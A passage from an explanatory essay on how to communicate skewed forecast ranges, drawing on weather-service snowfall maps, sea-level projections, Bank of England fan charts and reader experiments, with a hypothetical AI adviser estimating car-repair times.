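The US National Weather Service attaches a probability to its bad case. Its experimental snowfall maps show a "high end amount", an upper-end scenario for planning, with a 1 in 10 chance of more snow. The expected snowfall and a low-end amount appear separately. One of the agency's public guides gives the example of Jackson, Wyoming, where 2.5 inches are expected but as little as 1 inch or as much as 4 inches is possible. Forecast training slides published by NCTCOG, a council of local governments in Texas, describe high-end amounts as mainly for emergency managers, who have the most to lose from a surprise.

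In an early trial, Watson, Watling and colleagues found that the forecasts for the winter of 2014–15 were accurate and statistically reliable, and that emergency managers and the public received them well.

It is less clear what people do with forecast ranges. *NWS Partners' Preferences, Perceptions, and Uses of Probabilistic Winter Forecast Information* (Rogers, Serr and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,503 completed survey responses from officials and others in the central United States who rely on National Weather Service forecasts. Given a forecast of 2–8 inches of snow, most said they would prepare for the middle of the range. More than a third of emergency managers and transport officials would prepare for the high end. Among school officials, 16% would prepare for the high end and 12% for the low end.

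The survey also asked which format respondents preferred for forecasts with probabilities. The most popular, chosen by 39%, was an 80% chance of 2–8 inches, while 36% preferred a narrower range with separate low-end and high-end amounts. The survey measured intentions and preferences, so it doesn't show whether anyone prepared better for an actual storm.

Forecasters can check a 90th percentile for snowfall after one winter, but nobody can yet check a projection of sea level in 2100. People with more at stake depend more on the tails of a forecast, which are its least certain part. *A high-end estimate of sea level rise for practitioners* notes that risk-averse planners often need information about the tails, which existing models define poorly.

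California's coastal planners saw the state's high-end sea-level projection for 2100 go from 1.4 metres in 2013 to 3.1 metres in 2018, then down to 2.0 metres in 2024 (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025, *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*). Much of the jump came from a 2016 study of collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs, a process that later research suggests will play at most a minor role this century. A federal "Extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres also contributed. It came from fitting a lognormal curve to earlier estimates and reading off the value at a probability of about one in a thousand.

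Lipscomb and colleagues call the result "whiplash" and argue that consistent standards of evidence would have moved the figure only from 1.4 to about 1.5 metres. Their evidence is the shifting guidance, and they do not tally any money wasted on oversized sea walls.

They still want planners to see bad cases, labelled by the strength of the evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives two figures for the 95th percentile of sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions. The first, 1.6 metres, includes only processes that scientists understand with at least medium confidence. The second, 2.4 metres, also includes poorly understood ones. New Zealand plans around the better-supported projections and uses the others only for further stress tests. The country's high-end figure rose from 1.05 metres in 2017 to 1.1 metres in 2024.

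Planners can also allow for the bad case without fully building for it at the start. Lipscomb and colleagues describe a levee with a 75-year life, where the likely upper bound is a rise of 1.0 metre, with a small chance of 1.5 metres. The designers might build for 1.0 metre and leave room to reinforce the levee later.

### Counting caution twice

The main technical objection to downside-first advice is that other people may add their own safety margins. Suppose the AI system guesses that delays are costly and answers "18 days", the 80th percentile, without explaining that this includes a margin. The owner takes 18 days as the typical length. Knowing that repairs often overrun, the owner multiplies it by 1.8, the correct margin for a cost ratio of 4 to 1, and books a hire car for 32 days. That is the 95th percentile, which would be right only if a day short cost about 21 times as much as a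 day too many. The average bill is €354, more than the €334 the owner would have paid by booking the median with no margin. The garage may also have padded its own estimate, which would add a third margin.

The snowfall survey suggests that no single correction would fix this. If forecasters quietly raised their figures, officials who plan for the middle might benefit, but those who already prepare for the high end would overprepare.

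The method of adding the margin matters too. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (2017) describes two ways to allow for unequal costs when forecasting what an asset will later be worth. One is to make an ordinary forecast, then subtract a fixed percentage. The other, quantile regression, estimates the desired quantile directly. The first method leaves the forecaster with the original estimate to show, while the second gives the reader only the cautious figure, with no way to work back to the middle. But a fixed percentage suits only jobs with the same relative spread. An 80% margin is right for the erratic garage, but it would give 22 days for the steady one, where the correct figure is about 16.

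Supporters of downside-first advice can reply that the adviser should leave the central estimate unchanged, state the bad case separately and ask about the stakes. Asked about the repair, the adviser might say: "One repair in ten takes more than 25 days, though half are done within 10. Would a long delay cause you problems?" This still begins with the downside, but it also gives the owner the median, so the owner can add a margin just once. If the owner mentions the wedding, the adviser can give the 32% chance of missing it, and if the owner mentions a hire car, the adviser can ask about the prices and suggest 18 days.

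The owner doesn't need to know the cost ratio precisely. If the true ratio is 4 to 1, an owner who guesses 3 to 1 would book 16 days and one who guesses 6 to 1 would book 21, and either would pay less than €5 extra on average. A rough answer about the stakes is therefore much better than none. When the adviser can't ask, it can give everyone both figures with their probabilities, as the Weather Service does.

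Giving the two figures separately makes putting the downside first similar to reporting the true shape of the distribution. The two approaches still differ in which figure comes first, an emphasis that could mislead, and in whether they include the good tail. Kirkebøen's results with survival curves suggest that the good tail should be included, so the adviser could add that one repair in ten is done in about 4 days.

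## The case for symmetric ranges

People who prefer symmetric ranges doubt that an adviser usually knows the true shape of a distribution, which it must know to report that shape or quote the bad tail. Forecasters are often fairly good at estimating the middle of a distribution and worse at estimating its width. Judging which side is longer is harder still, because it depends on rare outcomes. Supporters of symmetric ranges also argue that a skew in the wrong direction does more harm than no skew, and that "10 days, give or take 5" is easy to check against what happened.

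A skew in the wrong direction can add more error than a correct one removes. Suppose the true mean lies *d* days above or below the adviser's central estimate, and the adviser always gets the size of this gap right but sometimes gets the direction wrong. Leaving out the skew gives a squared error of *d*². A correct skew removes that error, but a wrong one puts the estimate 2*d* days from the true mean and raises the squared error to 4*d*², an increase of 3*d*². The adviser must therefore get the direction right more than three times in four for skewing to reduce squared error on average.

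A less reliable adviser can still gain a little by stating a smaller skew. If it gets the direction of the skew right with probability *p*, the best shift to state is (2*p* − 1) · *d*, where *d* is the full shift. That is a fifth of *d* when *p* is 60%, and zero when *p* is 50%.

Adding skew where there is none is a milder mistake. If an adviser gave the symmetric routine job a range of the correct width but as lopsided as the repair's, the expected interval score would rise from 7.0 to 8.0, or about 15%. The opposite mistake, centring the repair's range on its median at the same width, raised the score by 13%, so neither default is clearly safer. The argument for symmetry is strongest where the adviser could get the direction of the skew wrong.

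### How many outcomes a check needs

Central banks often say that the risks to a forecast are "tilted" one way, and a few put numbers on the tilt. In 2010, for example, the Bank of Portugal estimated the chance that economic growth would fall below its central forecast at 54% for that year and 63% for the next, according to a survey of central banks' practice (Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld, 2011, *How informative are central bank assessments of macroeconomic risks?*).

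A checker who wanted an 80% chance of telling 54% from even odds, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 1,200 independent forecasts. Telling 63% from even odds would take about 115, which is still nearly 30 years of quarterly forecasts. Errors in a range's width can be detected with far fewer. If an adviser called "10 days, give or take 5" an 80% range but it covered only 56% of outcomes, about 25 repairs would be enough to reveal the error.

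### How a fan chart encodes skew

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts are the best test of the argument because they are the longest published record of forecasts with a stated skew. In February 1996 the Bank began to publish them as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen further into the future. The bands cover 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the distribution, and their colour fades towards the edges (Wallis 2004, *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*).

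Behind the bands is a two-piece normal distribution, made of two half bell curves of different widths joined at their peak. With the peak at *μ*, a width of *σ*₁ below it and a width of *σ*₂ above it, the density is

*A* · exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*₁²)) if *x* ≤ *μ*

*A* · exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*₂²)) if *x* > *μ*

where *A* = 2 / (√(2π) · (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂)) makes the total probability equal 1. Equal widths give an ordinary normal curve. If *σ*₂ is larger, the upper side is longer and holds more of the probability:

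chance of an outcome below the mode = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂)

mean − mode = √(2/π) · (*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)

In February 2002 the Bank's forecast for inflation two years later had a mode of 2.16% and a mean of 2.56%. Widths of 0.5 percentage points below the mode and 1.0 above it would produce that gap. With those widths, inflation would have a one in three chance of falling below the mode, the median would be 2.48%, and an 80% range leaving 10% on each side would run from about 1.6% to 3.6%. As with the repair times, the long tail pulls the mean above the median. Inflation turned out to be 2.30%, which was above the mode, as the committee expected, but closer to the mode than to the mean.

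The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, chose the settings. Lloyd, Mantoan and Manuel (2023), in *When Growth-at-Risk Hits the Fan*, explain that the mode drew on economic models, the width partly on past forecast errors, and the skew on the committee's judgement about the balance of risks. In 1997, for example, many British savers received windfalls when their building societies became banks. The Bank expected them to spend only a small part in the first year, but thought they were much more likely to exceed that amount than fall short of it, so it saw an upside risk to its forecast of consumer spending.

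The Bank of England used the mode as its headline inflation forecast. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that this implies an unrealistic "all-or-nothing" loss, which treats a small error as just as bad as a large one. When the risks were on the upside, the headline forecast was also lower than the mean forecast.

### The Bank's skew against the outcomes

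The first evaluation, in Wallis's *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (2003), used data up to mid-2001 and found that the fans widened too quickly and that "the excessive concern with the upside risks was not justified".

Wallis's later study, which covered outcomes up to the end of 2003, softens that verdict. Of 22 forecasts made a year ahead, 13 were skewed upward, four were skewed downward and five were symmetric. If the distributions had been right, about a quarter of the outcomes would have fallen in each quarter of the distribution, but the counts from lowest to highest were 4, 6, 9 and 3. Wallis concluded that little evidence of a problem with the skew remained, though only because the first three outcomes of 2003 all fell in the top quarter. The clearer fault was that the distributions were too wide, as their middle half contained 15 of the 22 outcomes instead of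 the expected 11.

In *How informative are macroeconomic risk forecasts?* (2008), Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested more directly whether the skew helped. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so if the Bank's skew was right, its mean forecasts should have had lower squared errors than its modes. The study covered forecasts made from early 1998 to the third quarter of 2007. Errors are in percentage points, and a predicted skew counts as right if inflation fell on the predicted side of the mode.

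| Quarters ahead | Forecasts | Root mean squared error of the mode | Root mean squared error of the mean | Skew calls in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 42% |
| 1 | 38 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 26% |
| 2 | 37 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 3 | 36 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 28% |
| 4 | 35 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 33% |
| 5 | 34 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 6 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 28% |
| 7 | 32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 35% |
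| 8 | 31 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 46% |

The mode did better at eight of the nine horizons. Of 194 skew calls, 64% pointed the wrong way. Even perfect calls would miss a third of the time if the less likely side had a one-in-three chance, but they should be right more than half the time.

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld also fitted a line to the forecasts:

outcome − mode = *a* + *b* · (mean − mode)

A slope *b* of 1 means the stated skew is correct on average. A slope of 0 means the skew contains no information, and a negative slope means outcomes tend to fall on the opposite side. The slope was indistinguishable from zero at five horizons and significantly negative at the other four, at a lenient 10% threshold. With *a* fixed at zero, the slope remained significantly negative at only one horizon. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld call the evidence that the skew pointed the wrong way "not particularly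 strong". The 194 calls are also far from independent, because one surprise in the exchange rate can throw off forecasts at several horizons.

Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld's 2011 study extended the record to mid-2010, with 42 to 50 forecasts per horizon, and again found no systematic connection between the Bank of England's skew and its forecast errors. The one apparent success, at eight quarters, disappeared when they analysed that horizon separately, and only half of the skews were in the right direction. The journal version, published in 2012, reports no significant link at any horizon. The comparison most relevant to symmetric ranges may be one they cite from Mitchell and Hall, who compared the Bank's skewed distributions for inflation a year ahead with symmetric versions and could not reject the hypothesis that the two were equally accurate.

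The 2011 study also covered Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, and those results mainly show how hard skew is to check. The sample had 27 forecasts from seven years, and dropping a single observation at one horizon changed the slope from 0.27 to −1.06. Since 2007 the Riksbank has drawn symmetric fan charts and described particular risks in separate scenarios.

### Why the skew failed

A committee that sees a risk to inflation has to identify which cause has lopsided risks, judge how lopsided they are, and work out the effect on prices. The Bank explained its forecasts in the late 1990s by saying it had feared a sharp fall in the pound, which did not come. In February 1998, its forecast for inflation two years later had a mode of 2.87% and a mean of 3.25%. Actual inflation was 2.09%.

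Forecasters also use skew for other purposes. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld list reasons given by the International Monetary Fund, including news that arrives after the central forecast is fixed and a suspicion that recent forecasts have been biased. They add that a skew can accommodate committee members who disagree with the majority. In such cases the skew partly replaces a change to the central estimate. An AI adviser that answers "10 days, but probably longer" may be doing the same, in which case it would do better to give a central estimate above 10 days.

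The evidence counts against another defence the Bank could offer, that its skew calls look poor because it acts on them. A warning of high inflation may lead the Bank to raise interest rates and so prevent the inflation, much as a car owner who hears about a possible delay may chase the garage. But interest rates take time to work, so this should hurt the skew calls most at long horizons, and Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found no such pattern.

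### Scenarios instead of fans

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after a period of large errors. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended eliminating the fan charts. He argued that they had "weak conceptual foundations", gave readers little information that the Bank could not convey more directly, and attracted little public attention. He also advised dropping the mean forecasts.

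Bernanke's review only partly supports symmetric ranges. He still wanted the Bank to discuss the balance of risks, but in words and alongside its record of past errors. The review also recommended publishing selected scenarios with the central forecast. A scenario might show what would happen if energy prices were 20% higher than expected. This shows how a bad outcome could arise without requiring the committee to state a skew, but readers can't tell how likely that outcome is unless the Bank adds a probability. Investors have the same difficulty with the EU's stress row.

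The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) still includes inflation projections. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) reports that scenarios and other analysis increasingly supplement the Bank's forecasts. The Bank has also started a fuller Forecast Evaluation Report, released its checking software publicly, and run an experiment on how people read forecast charts.

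The errors that prompted the review also show the limits of a symmetric range. The Bank's central projections fell far short of inflation in 2021 and 2022, so a range centred on them would have been centred too low, whether or not it was symmetric. Abiry and colleagues cite a staff estimate that energy price rises linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain about half of the shortfall in forecasts from late 2021.

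### Skew estimated from data

Economists who study financial crises have a different reply to the Bank's poor record, which is to take the skew from data instead of a committee. Their main tool is quantile regression, which fits a separate equation for each percentile:

*τ* quantile of the outcome = *a*(*τ*) + *b*(*τ*) · *x*

Here *x* is a warning sign, such as share-price volatility, and the method fits *a* and *b* by minimising the pinball loss at level *τ*. Because each percentile has its own *b*, the forecast's shape can change with conditions. Suppose a jump in volatility lowers the 5th percentile of economic growth by two points and the median by half a point, and leaves the 95th percentile unchanged. The forecast stretches downwards without anyone judging the balance of risks. The low percentile, often the 5th, is known as growth-at-risk. The equivalent for inflation is inflation-at-risk,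 which usually refers to the upper tail because high inflation is usually the worry.

Lloyd and colleagues compared growth-at-risk models with the Bank's fan charts for economic growth. Their basic model used share price volatility, the three-year change in private credit relative to the size of the economy, and recent growth, with data from 11 advanced economies between 1981 and 2018. In preliminary results, the models estimated the bad tail better than the fan charts, especially over the medium term, but were generally worse at estimating the centre of the distribution. Combining the two gave the best forecasts. Lloyd and colleagues therefore see a role for both, using the models to improve the committee's estimate of the tail.

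Newer work is less favourable to the models. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested quantile regressions on forecasts from 2004 to early 2025, fitting them only to data from before each forecast. For inflation, the fan charts were more accurate than the regressions at nearly every horizon, in both the tails and the centre. For growth, the regressions had better tail scores at four, eight and twelve quarters ahead, but not for the current or next quarter.

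Aikman and colleagues also tested calibration across all horizons together. For inflation, the fan charts and the regressions both passed all three versions of the test. For growth, the fan charts passed one version and the regressions passed none. This is work in progress and the models may improve, but so far data-driven skew has not beaten the committee's forecasts for inflation, even though the committee's own skew did badly there. The fan charts could still be more accurate because accuracy also depends on the centre and width of the forecast.

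Skew may be easier to predict for growth. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld suggested in 2011 that risk forecasts might work for growth if the economy switches between expansions and recessions, since a forecaster could then warn of a downturn during an expansion and of a recovery during a recession. Some support comes from the euro area, where Iseringhausen, Petrella and Theodoridis (2025) extracted a common measure of expected skewness from a large set of economic surveys. They report that this measure can improve forecasts of risks to economic activity and contains information beyond the surveys' average outlook and expected volatility.

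### Lopsided quantities and lopsided judgements

The Bank's experience suggests that an AI adviser should be wary of deciding, from a general impression of one repair, that the risks are on the late side, but it does not show that outcomes are symmetric. The slope *b* measures whether *changes* in the stated skew matched what happened. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld note that if inflation were always skewed upwards, this would appear in the constant *a*, even if the committee's judgements about skew contained no information. Their main result therefore applies to skew that people judge afresh for each forecast, and much less to quantities that are always skewed.

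Repair times have this kind of lasting skew, and it is strong enough to check quickly. In the running example, 76% of repairs take longer than the most likely length of 6.1 days, and 27 past jobs would usually be enough to distinguish that share from 50%. A garage with a year of invoices has better evidence for its skew than the Bank of England had for its own after a decade.

An adviser can convey this kind of skew without estimating anything extra. Limpert and Stahel's "times or divided by" needs only a centre and a width, like "give or take". For the repair, "10 days, times or divided by 2.45" gives the correct 80% range of 4.1 to 24.5 days. For the routine job, where outcomes are symmetric, the same form would give 7.8 to 12.9 days instead of 7.4 to 12.6, and the expected interval score would be only about 1% worse. A ratio is therefore a safer default for durations than a symmetric range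 in days. That does not extend to quantities such as inflation, which can fall below zero and whose skew can change direction.

Skew that comes from the details of one case needs more caution. If the adviser has no record of how such calls turned out, a small adjustment or none is safer, because the skew may be in the wrong direction. A specific event with few possible outcomes is an exception. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld say that forecasters might prefer to present a possible change in sales tax, for example, as a scenario. Similarly, the adviser can tell the car's owner that the job should take about a week if the garage has the part in stock and about three weeks if it has to order one, and the owner can phone the garage to find out.

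## How readers take a plain range

An owner who hears "4 to 25 days" has to guess whether day 6 is more likely than day 20. That guess affects how long the owner thinks a typical repair takes and how risky the wedding date looks. Several experiments have examined what people infer when they know only the ends of a range, or the ends and a best estimate.

### What people picture between the ends

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory report three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (2015). Participants read a numerical range and said how they thought the values inside it were distributed. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), a manual for the European Food Safety Authority, they could answer that all values were equally likely, that values in the middle were more likely, or that values at the ends were more likely. The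 first two answers were roughly equally common, and a few participants chose the third.

The answers were similar whether the range described an outcome or a probability. People were more likely to picture a roughly normal curve if they were better with numbers or if they saw a best estimate inside the range. Readers disagreed less when they saw a simple graph of the distribution.

A later experiment found a much stronger preference for the middle. McDowell and Kause (2021), in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, showed 1,717 online participants results for invented allergy drugs. About a quarter saw a range, for example that 30 to 50 of every 100 people who took the drug would have a strong allergic reaction. Of these participants, 63% thought values in the middle were more likely, 20% thought all values were equally likely,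 10% favoured the low end and 6% favoured the high end. The results were similar for tables, bar graphs and grids of icons.

The order of the questions may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies. McDowell and Kause's participants gave a single best estimate for each of two drugs before they answered the question about shape. About 65% of those estimates were exactly the midpoint of the range, and people who have just named the midpoint may be more inclined to say it is more likely than other values. The participants were also unusually well educated. The share of readers who picture a bell curve varies with the setting, but in this experiment only about one in six pictured a lopsided distribution without a cue.

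Telling readers the shape of a distribution may not fully replace the shape they already imagine. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) told people bidding in an auction that their opponent's bid was equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range. Although participants could earn money for accurate beliefs, they tended to report that bids somewhere inside the range were likelier than those near its ends. The researchers ruled out misunderstanding of the uniform distribution as an explanation.

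Readers' wishes and opinions also affect how they interpret a range. In *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues showed people a range for future global warming. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who were more accepting of climate change tended to see a normal curve or to think the higher values more likely. Those who were less accepting tended to see all values as equally likely or to favour the lower ones. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, but it weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear.

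An owner who wants the car back for a wedding might similarly favour the early end of "4 to 25 days". This is a guess, since the experiments concerned worldviews, not car repairs, but a bare range easily allows that reading.

### A bell curve over a lopsided repair

A best estimate in the middle of a range encourages people to picture a bell curve, which is right for a symmetric quantity. For the repair, picturing one leads to errors that depend on which numbers the owner has.

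The table compares the true distribution with three pictures an owner might form from the correct 80% range of 4.1 to 24.5 days. The first two owners know only the ends of the range and that one repair in ten falls beyond each end. The third also hears "best estimate 10 days" and pictures a normal curve around 10 with the same overall width.

| Event | True chance | Ends only, flat inside | Ends only, bell curve | Bell curve around 10 days |
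|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair takes less than 4.1 days | 10% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Repair takes more than 10 days | 50% | 67% | 71% | 50% |
| Car is not ready by day 14 | 32% | 51% | 52% | 31% |
| Repair takes more than 24.5 days | 10% | 10% | 10% | 3% |

Without a best estimate, it hardly matters whether the owner pictures a flat distribution or a bell curve. Both have their middle at 14.3 days, although 70% of repairs finish before then, so the range makes the typical repair look slower than it is. Both also suggest about an even chance that the repair will be finished in time for the wedding.

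Adding the best estimate improves the third owner's picture of the middle of the distribution and almost exactly corrects their estimate of the risk for the wedding, but it makes them too hopeful about the worst cases. They think that about one repair in thirty takes more than 24.5 days, when in fact one in ten does.

How much this matters depends on the decision. With the hire car and its 4 to 1 cost ratio, the owner who was given only the ends of the range would book 21 days if they pictured a bell. The owner who pictured a bell around 10 would book about 17. Both are close enough to the best figure of 18 days that the average bill would rise by less than €5. But for someone who needs to know how long the slowest one in twenty repairs take, the bell around 10 gives 23 days or more, while the true figure is 32 or more.

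Some readers will notice that 10 is nearer to 4 than to 25 and correct for it. An adviser who wants to rely on that needs evidence about how people react to asymmetric ranges, and experiments with symmetric ranges cannot provide it.

A graph can help only if it shows the right distribution. A normal curve drawn over the repair's range would mislead readers about the distribution's shape more than the numbers alone would. Some common charts also bias readers. Van der Bles and colleagues report that readers of bar charts judge values inside the bar to be likelier than values outside it, and that error bars do little to correct this. A bar reaching up to 10 days could make early finishes seem likelier than late ones. Readers made more accurate judgements with violin plots, whose width shows the probability of each value, and with plots that fade towards unlikely values.

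*Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015) found that the type of chart also affected how likely people thought values outside the drawn range were. Hart and colleagues advise communicators who use box plots, which mark a few quantiles with a box and lines, to describe the underlying distribution in words or with another graphic.

### The stated confidence level

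The probability attached to a range also affects how readers interpret it. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 200 psychology students the average yearly rainfall of four invented towns, each with a range centred on the average. The stated chance that next year's rainfall would fall inside the range was 60%, 75%, 90% or 95%. They chose the widths so that all four ranges implied the same normal curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches.

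The students then estimated the chance that rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, with less than 20 seconds for each estimate. The correct answers were always 38%, 68% and 86%. Rinne and Mazzocco worked out whether a normal curve, a flat distribution or a curve with a sharper peak best fitted each student's three answers.

The table gives the results for the 194 students with usable answers. Its last two columns apply the same confidence levels to the car repair.

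| Stated level | Rainfall range | Answers best fitted by a normal curve | Answers best fitted by a flat distribution | Repair range in days | Midpoint of repair range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±5 inches | 79 | 32 | 5.5 to 18.0 | 11.8 |
| 75% | ±7 inches | 78 | 48 | 4.5 to 22.4 | 13.4 |
| 90% | ±10 inches | 54 | 85 | 3.2 to 31.6 | 17.4 |
| 95% | ±12 inches | 38 | 94 | 2.5 to 39.4 | 21.0 |

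Students given a 95% range of ±12 inches put the chance of rainfall within 6 inches of the average at 58% instead of 68%. Even those whose answers fitted a normal curve pictured too wide a curve, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 inches. This is probably because the ends of a 95% range lie in the tails, where people have little experience. Narrowing the range from ±12 to ±10 inches removes a sixth of its width but only five percentage points of probability, and many students seem to have reduced the probability in proportion to the width.

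People who are comfortable with arithmetic are more likely to take that shortcut. Students with high scores on a maths test made smaller errors overall, but more than half of them gave answers that best fitted a flat distribution at the 90% and 95% levels. This complicates Dieckmann and colleagues' finding that numerate people tend to picture a normal curve. People may recognise a bell curve as the right shape when asked, but not use it when they estimate probabilities quickly. The classification is also rough, because it rests on three answers per student and the different curves often fitted almost equally well.

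Rinne and Mazzocco recommend 75% ranges for everyday use, but their experiment concerned symmetric rainfall, where the midpoint is the same at every probability level. For the repair, the same distribution gives a midpoint of 12 days at 60% and 21 days at 95%. Most of McDowell and Kause's participants took the midpoint as their best estimate, so an AI system that gives a wide range without a central figure could lead people to expect an ordinary repair to take three weeks.

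### Fan charts and missed forecasts

Bernanke doubted that readers learned much from the Bank of England's fan charts. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank staff working paper, tested what readers get from them. Its first part compared six ways to present an inflation forecast. The participants were 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff.

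People found the simplest format, a line showing only the most likely path of inflation, the easiest to understand. The public rated it 4.9 out of 7 and the experts 6.2, while fan charts came second with 4.1 and 5.8. But half of the public thought the line showed little uncertainty, while the other half correctly answered that they couldn't tell. When asked how likely inflation was to fall between two given values, more than three-quarters of the public named a probability, though the line gave them no basis for one, as nearly all the experts recognised.

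Dot plots, which showed the separate forecasts of nine experts, caused similar confusion. Many readers took agreement between the forecasters as a sign that inflation itself was fairly certain. Readers could make the same mistake when an AI system reports how closely several of its sampled answers agree.

The other four formats gave at least some information about the spread. The table shows how many members of the public correctly answered two questions about it.

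| Format | What it showed around the forecast | Knew that outcomes near the forecast were likelier | Gave the right chance of a stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan chart | 70% and 90% bands | 68% | 50% |
| Plain range | 99% limits | 60% | 17% |
| Box and whiskers | 50% box, 99% whiskers | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer | a dial with the probability of each band | 65% | 42% |

Readers of the plain range did badly on the second question because they knew only the outer limits. McMahon and colleagues treated one of the other answers as understandable rather than wrong, so 17% is a harsh score, but readers did better when a chart showed an inner band as well as an outer one. About 80% of the public could identify the most likely value in every format, so the extra detail did not hide the central forecast.

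These results apply to symmetric forecasts. McMahon and colleagues generated the inflation paths by adding random shocks from normal distributions with a mean of zero, so a reader who pictured a bell curve around the central line was right. The Bank's real fan charts have often been lopsided, and the experiment didn't test whether readers notice that.

In the second part of the study, 1,600 people saw 12 years of inflation data and forecast inflation for the next three years. They then saw a central bank's forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart covering 70% or 90% of outcomes, and could revise their own. Next they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast, and revised again. Finally, they saw an updated forecast from the bank. Each person did this twice, once with a line and once with a fan chart, and earned more for accurate answers.

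At the start, 65% of participants' forecasts for the last year were within half a percentage point of the best possible forecast. That share rose to 90% after they saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the bank's forecast missed, and recovered to 84% after the bank issued a new one.

Fan charts initially had slightly less influence. People who saw them ended up about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw a line. After a miss, the result depended on its direction:

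| Kind of miss | How much closer fan-chart readers stayed to the best forecast |
|---|---|
| All misses together | 0.01 points (not statistically significant) |
| Misses that took inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast | 0.05 points |
| Large misses of that kind | 0.12 points |
| Large misses of that kind with inflation above forecast | 0.25 points |

McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an "insurance policy" for the bank's credibility. Like insurance, it helped mainly in the worst cases, and the benefit disappears when averaged over all misses. The benefit was also short-lived, and the two groups no longer differed significantly after the updated forecast. The experiment measured how close people's forecasts stayed to the bank's, not how much they trusted the bank. Outside an experiment, people who feel misled might ignore the next forecast altogether, which would make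 the early protection more important.

An AI adviser faces a comparable case when it tells an owner "10 days" and the owner is still waiting on day 20. The owner might be more willing to believe the system's next estimate if the first had been a range that included day 20. A range of "10 days, give or take 5" would help less, because it stops at day 15. McMahon and colleagues found that the 70% and 90% fans softened the effect of a missed forecast about equally, which suggests that admitting uncertainty matters more for credibility than the exact width of the range. But they did not vary the skew of the fans, so they could not show whether a longer band on the bad side would have helped further.

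The width of the range shown did affect people's own sense of uncertainty. Participants gave a lower and an upper limit that they thought would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% chose a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the middle half of past outcomes. Seeing a 90% fan widened the ranges by about 0.12 points compared with seeing a line, while a 70% fan had little effect at that stage. The response form may explain part of this pattern, because many people at first kept its preset width of 1.4 points.

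This differs from Rinne and Mazzocco's advice to avoid 90% and 95% ranges because the two experiments dealt with different errors. The students received a correct range but underestimated how much of the probability lay near its centre. McMahon and colleagues' participants set their own limits too close together. An adviser therefore has reason to give both a narrower range, which helps with the first error, and a wider one, which helps with the second. For the repair, the adviser could say "half take between 6 and 16 days, and eight in ten take between 4 and 25".

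### Whether people still use the advice

McDowell and Kause found little support for the worry that an adviser who shows a range will lose the user's confidence. People who saw a range for a drug's effect trusted the information as much as people who saw one number, and they were not significantly less willing to take the drug.

Leaving out the range had a worse effect. A separate group read the figure for a placebo and a statement that there were too few studies to estimate the drug's benefit. About half of them assumed a large benefit, guessing that the drug would prevent strong reactions in at least 20 more people out of every 100 than the placebo did. The group also rated the information as less trustworthy and less useful than people who had seen a range did.

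Expressing uncertainty may reduce people's reliance on advice more when the advice comes from an AI system. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI system. Those who learned that the system's predictions were uncertain relied on them less than those who saw no uncertainty. But they were modestly more satisfied with the system and found it more useful, so satisfaction ratings would not show the drop in reliance.

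Lower reliance helps if people had been following the predictions too closely, and hurts if they replace good predictions with worse guesses of their own. Reliance fell more when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the system's knowledge. Arguably, it should have fallen more in the second case. If repair times vary unpredictably from job to job, the owner's guess is subject to the same variation and has no advantage over the system's. But if the system doesn't know which part has failed and the owner does, the owner has good reason to adjust its estimate.

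## How readers take skewed ranges and worst cases

A careful reader can tell from a skewed range, but not from a symmetric one, which direction big surprises will tend to go. In "about 10 days, but anywhere from 4 to 25", the best estimate is much closer to 4 than to 25, so big surprises will tend to be late ones. But a reader might also treat the 25 as the forecast, or dismiss it as too unlikely to plan for. Both reactions have occurred in experiments.

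### Taking the top figure as the answer

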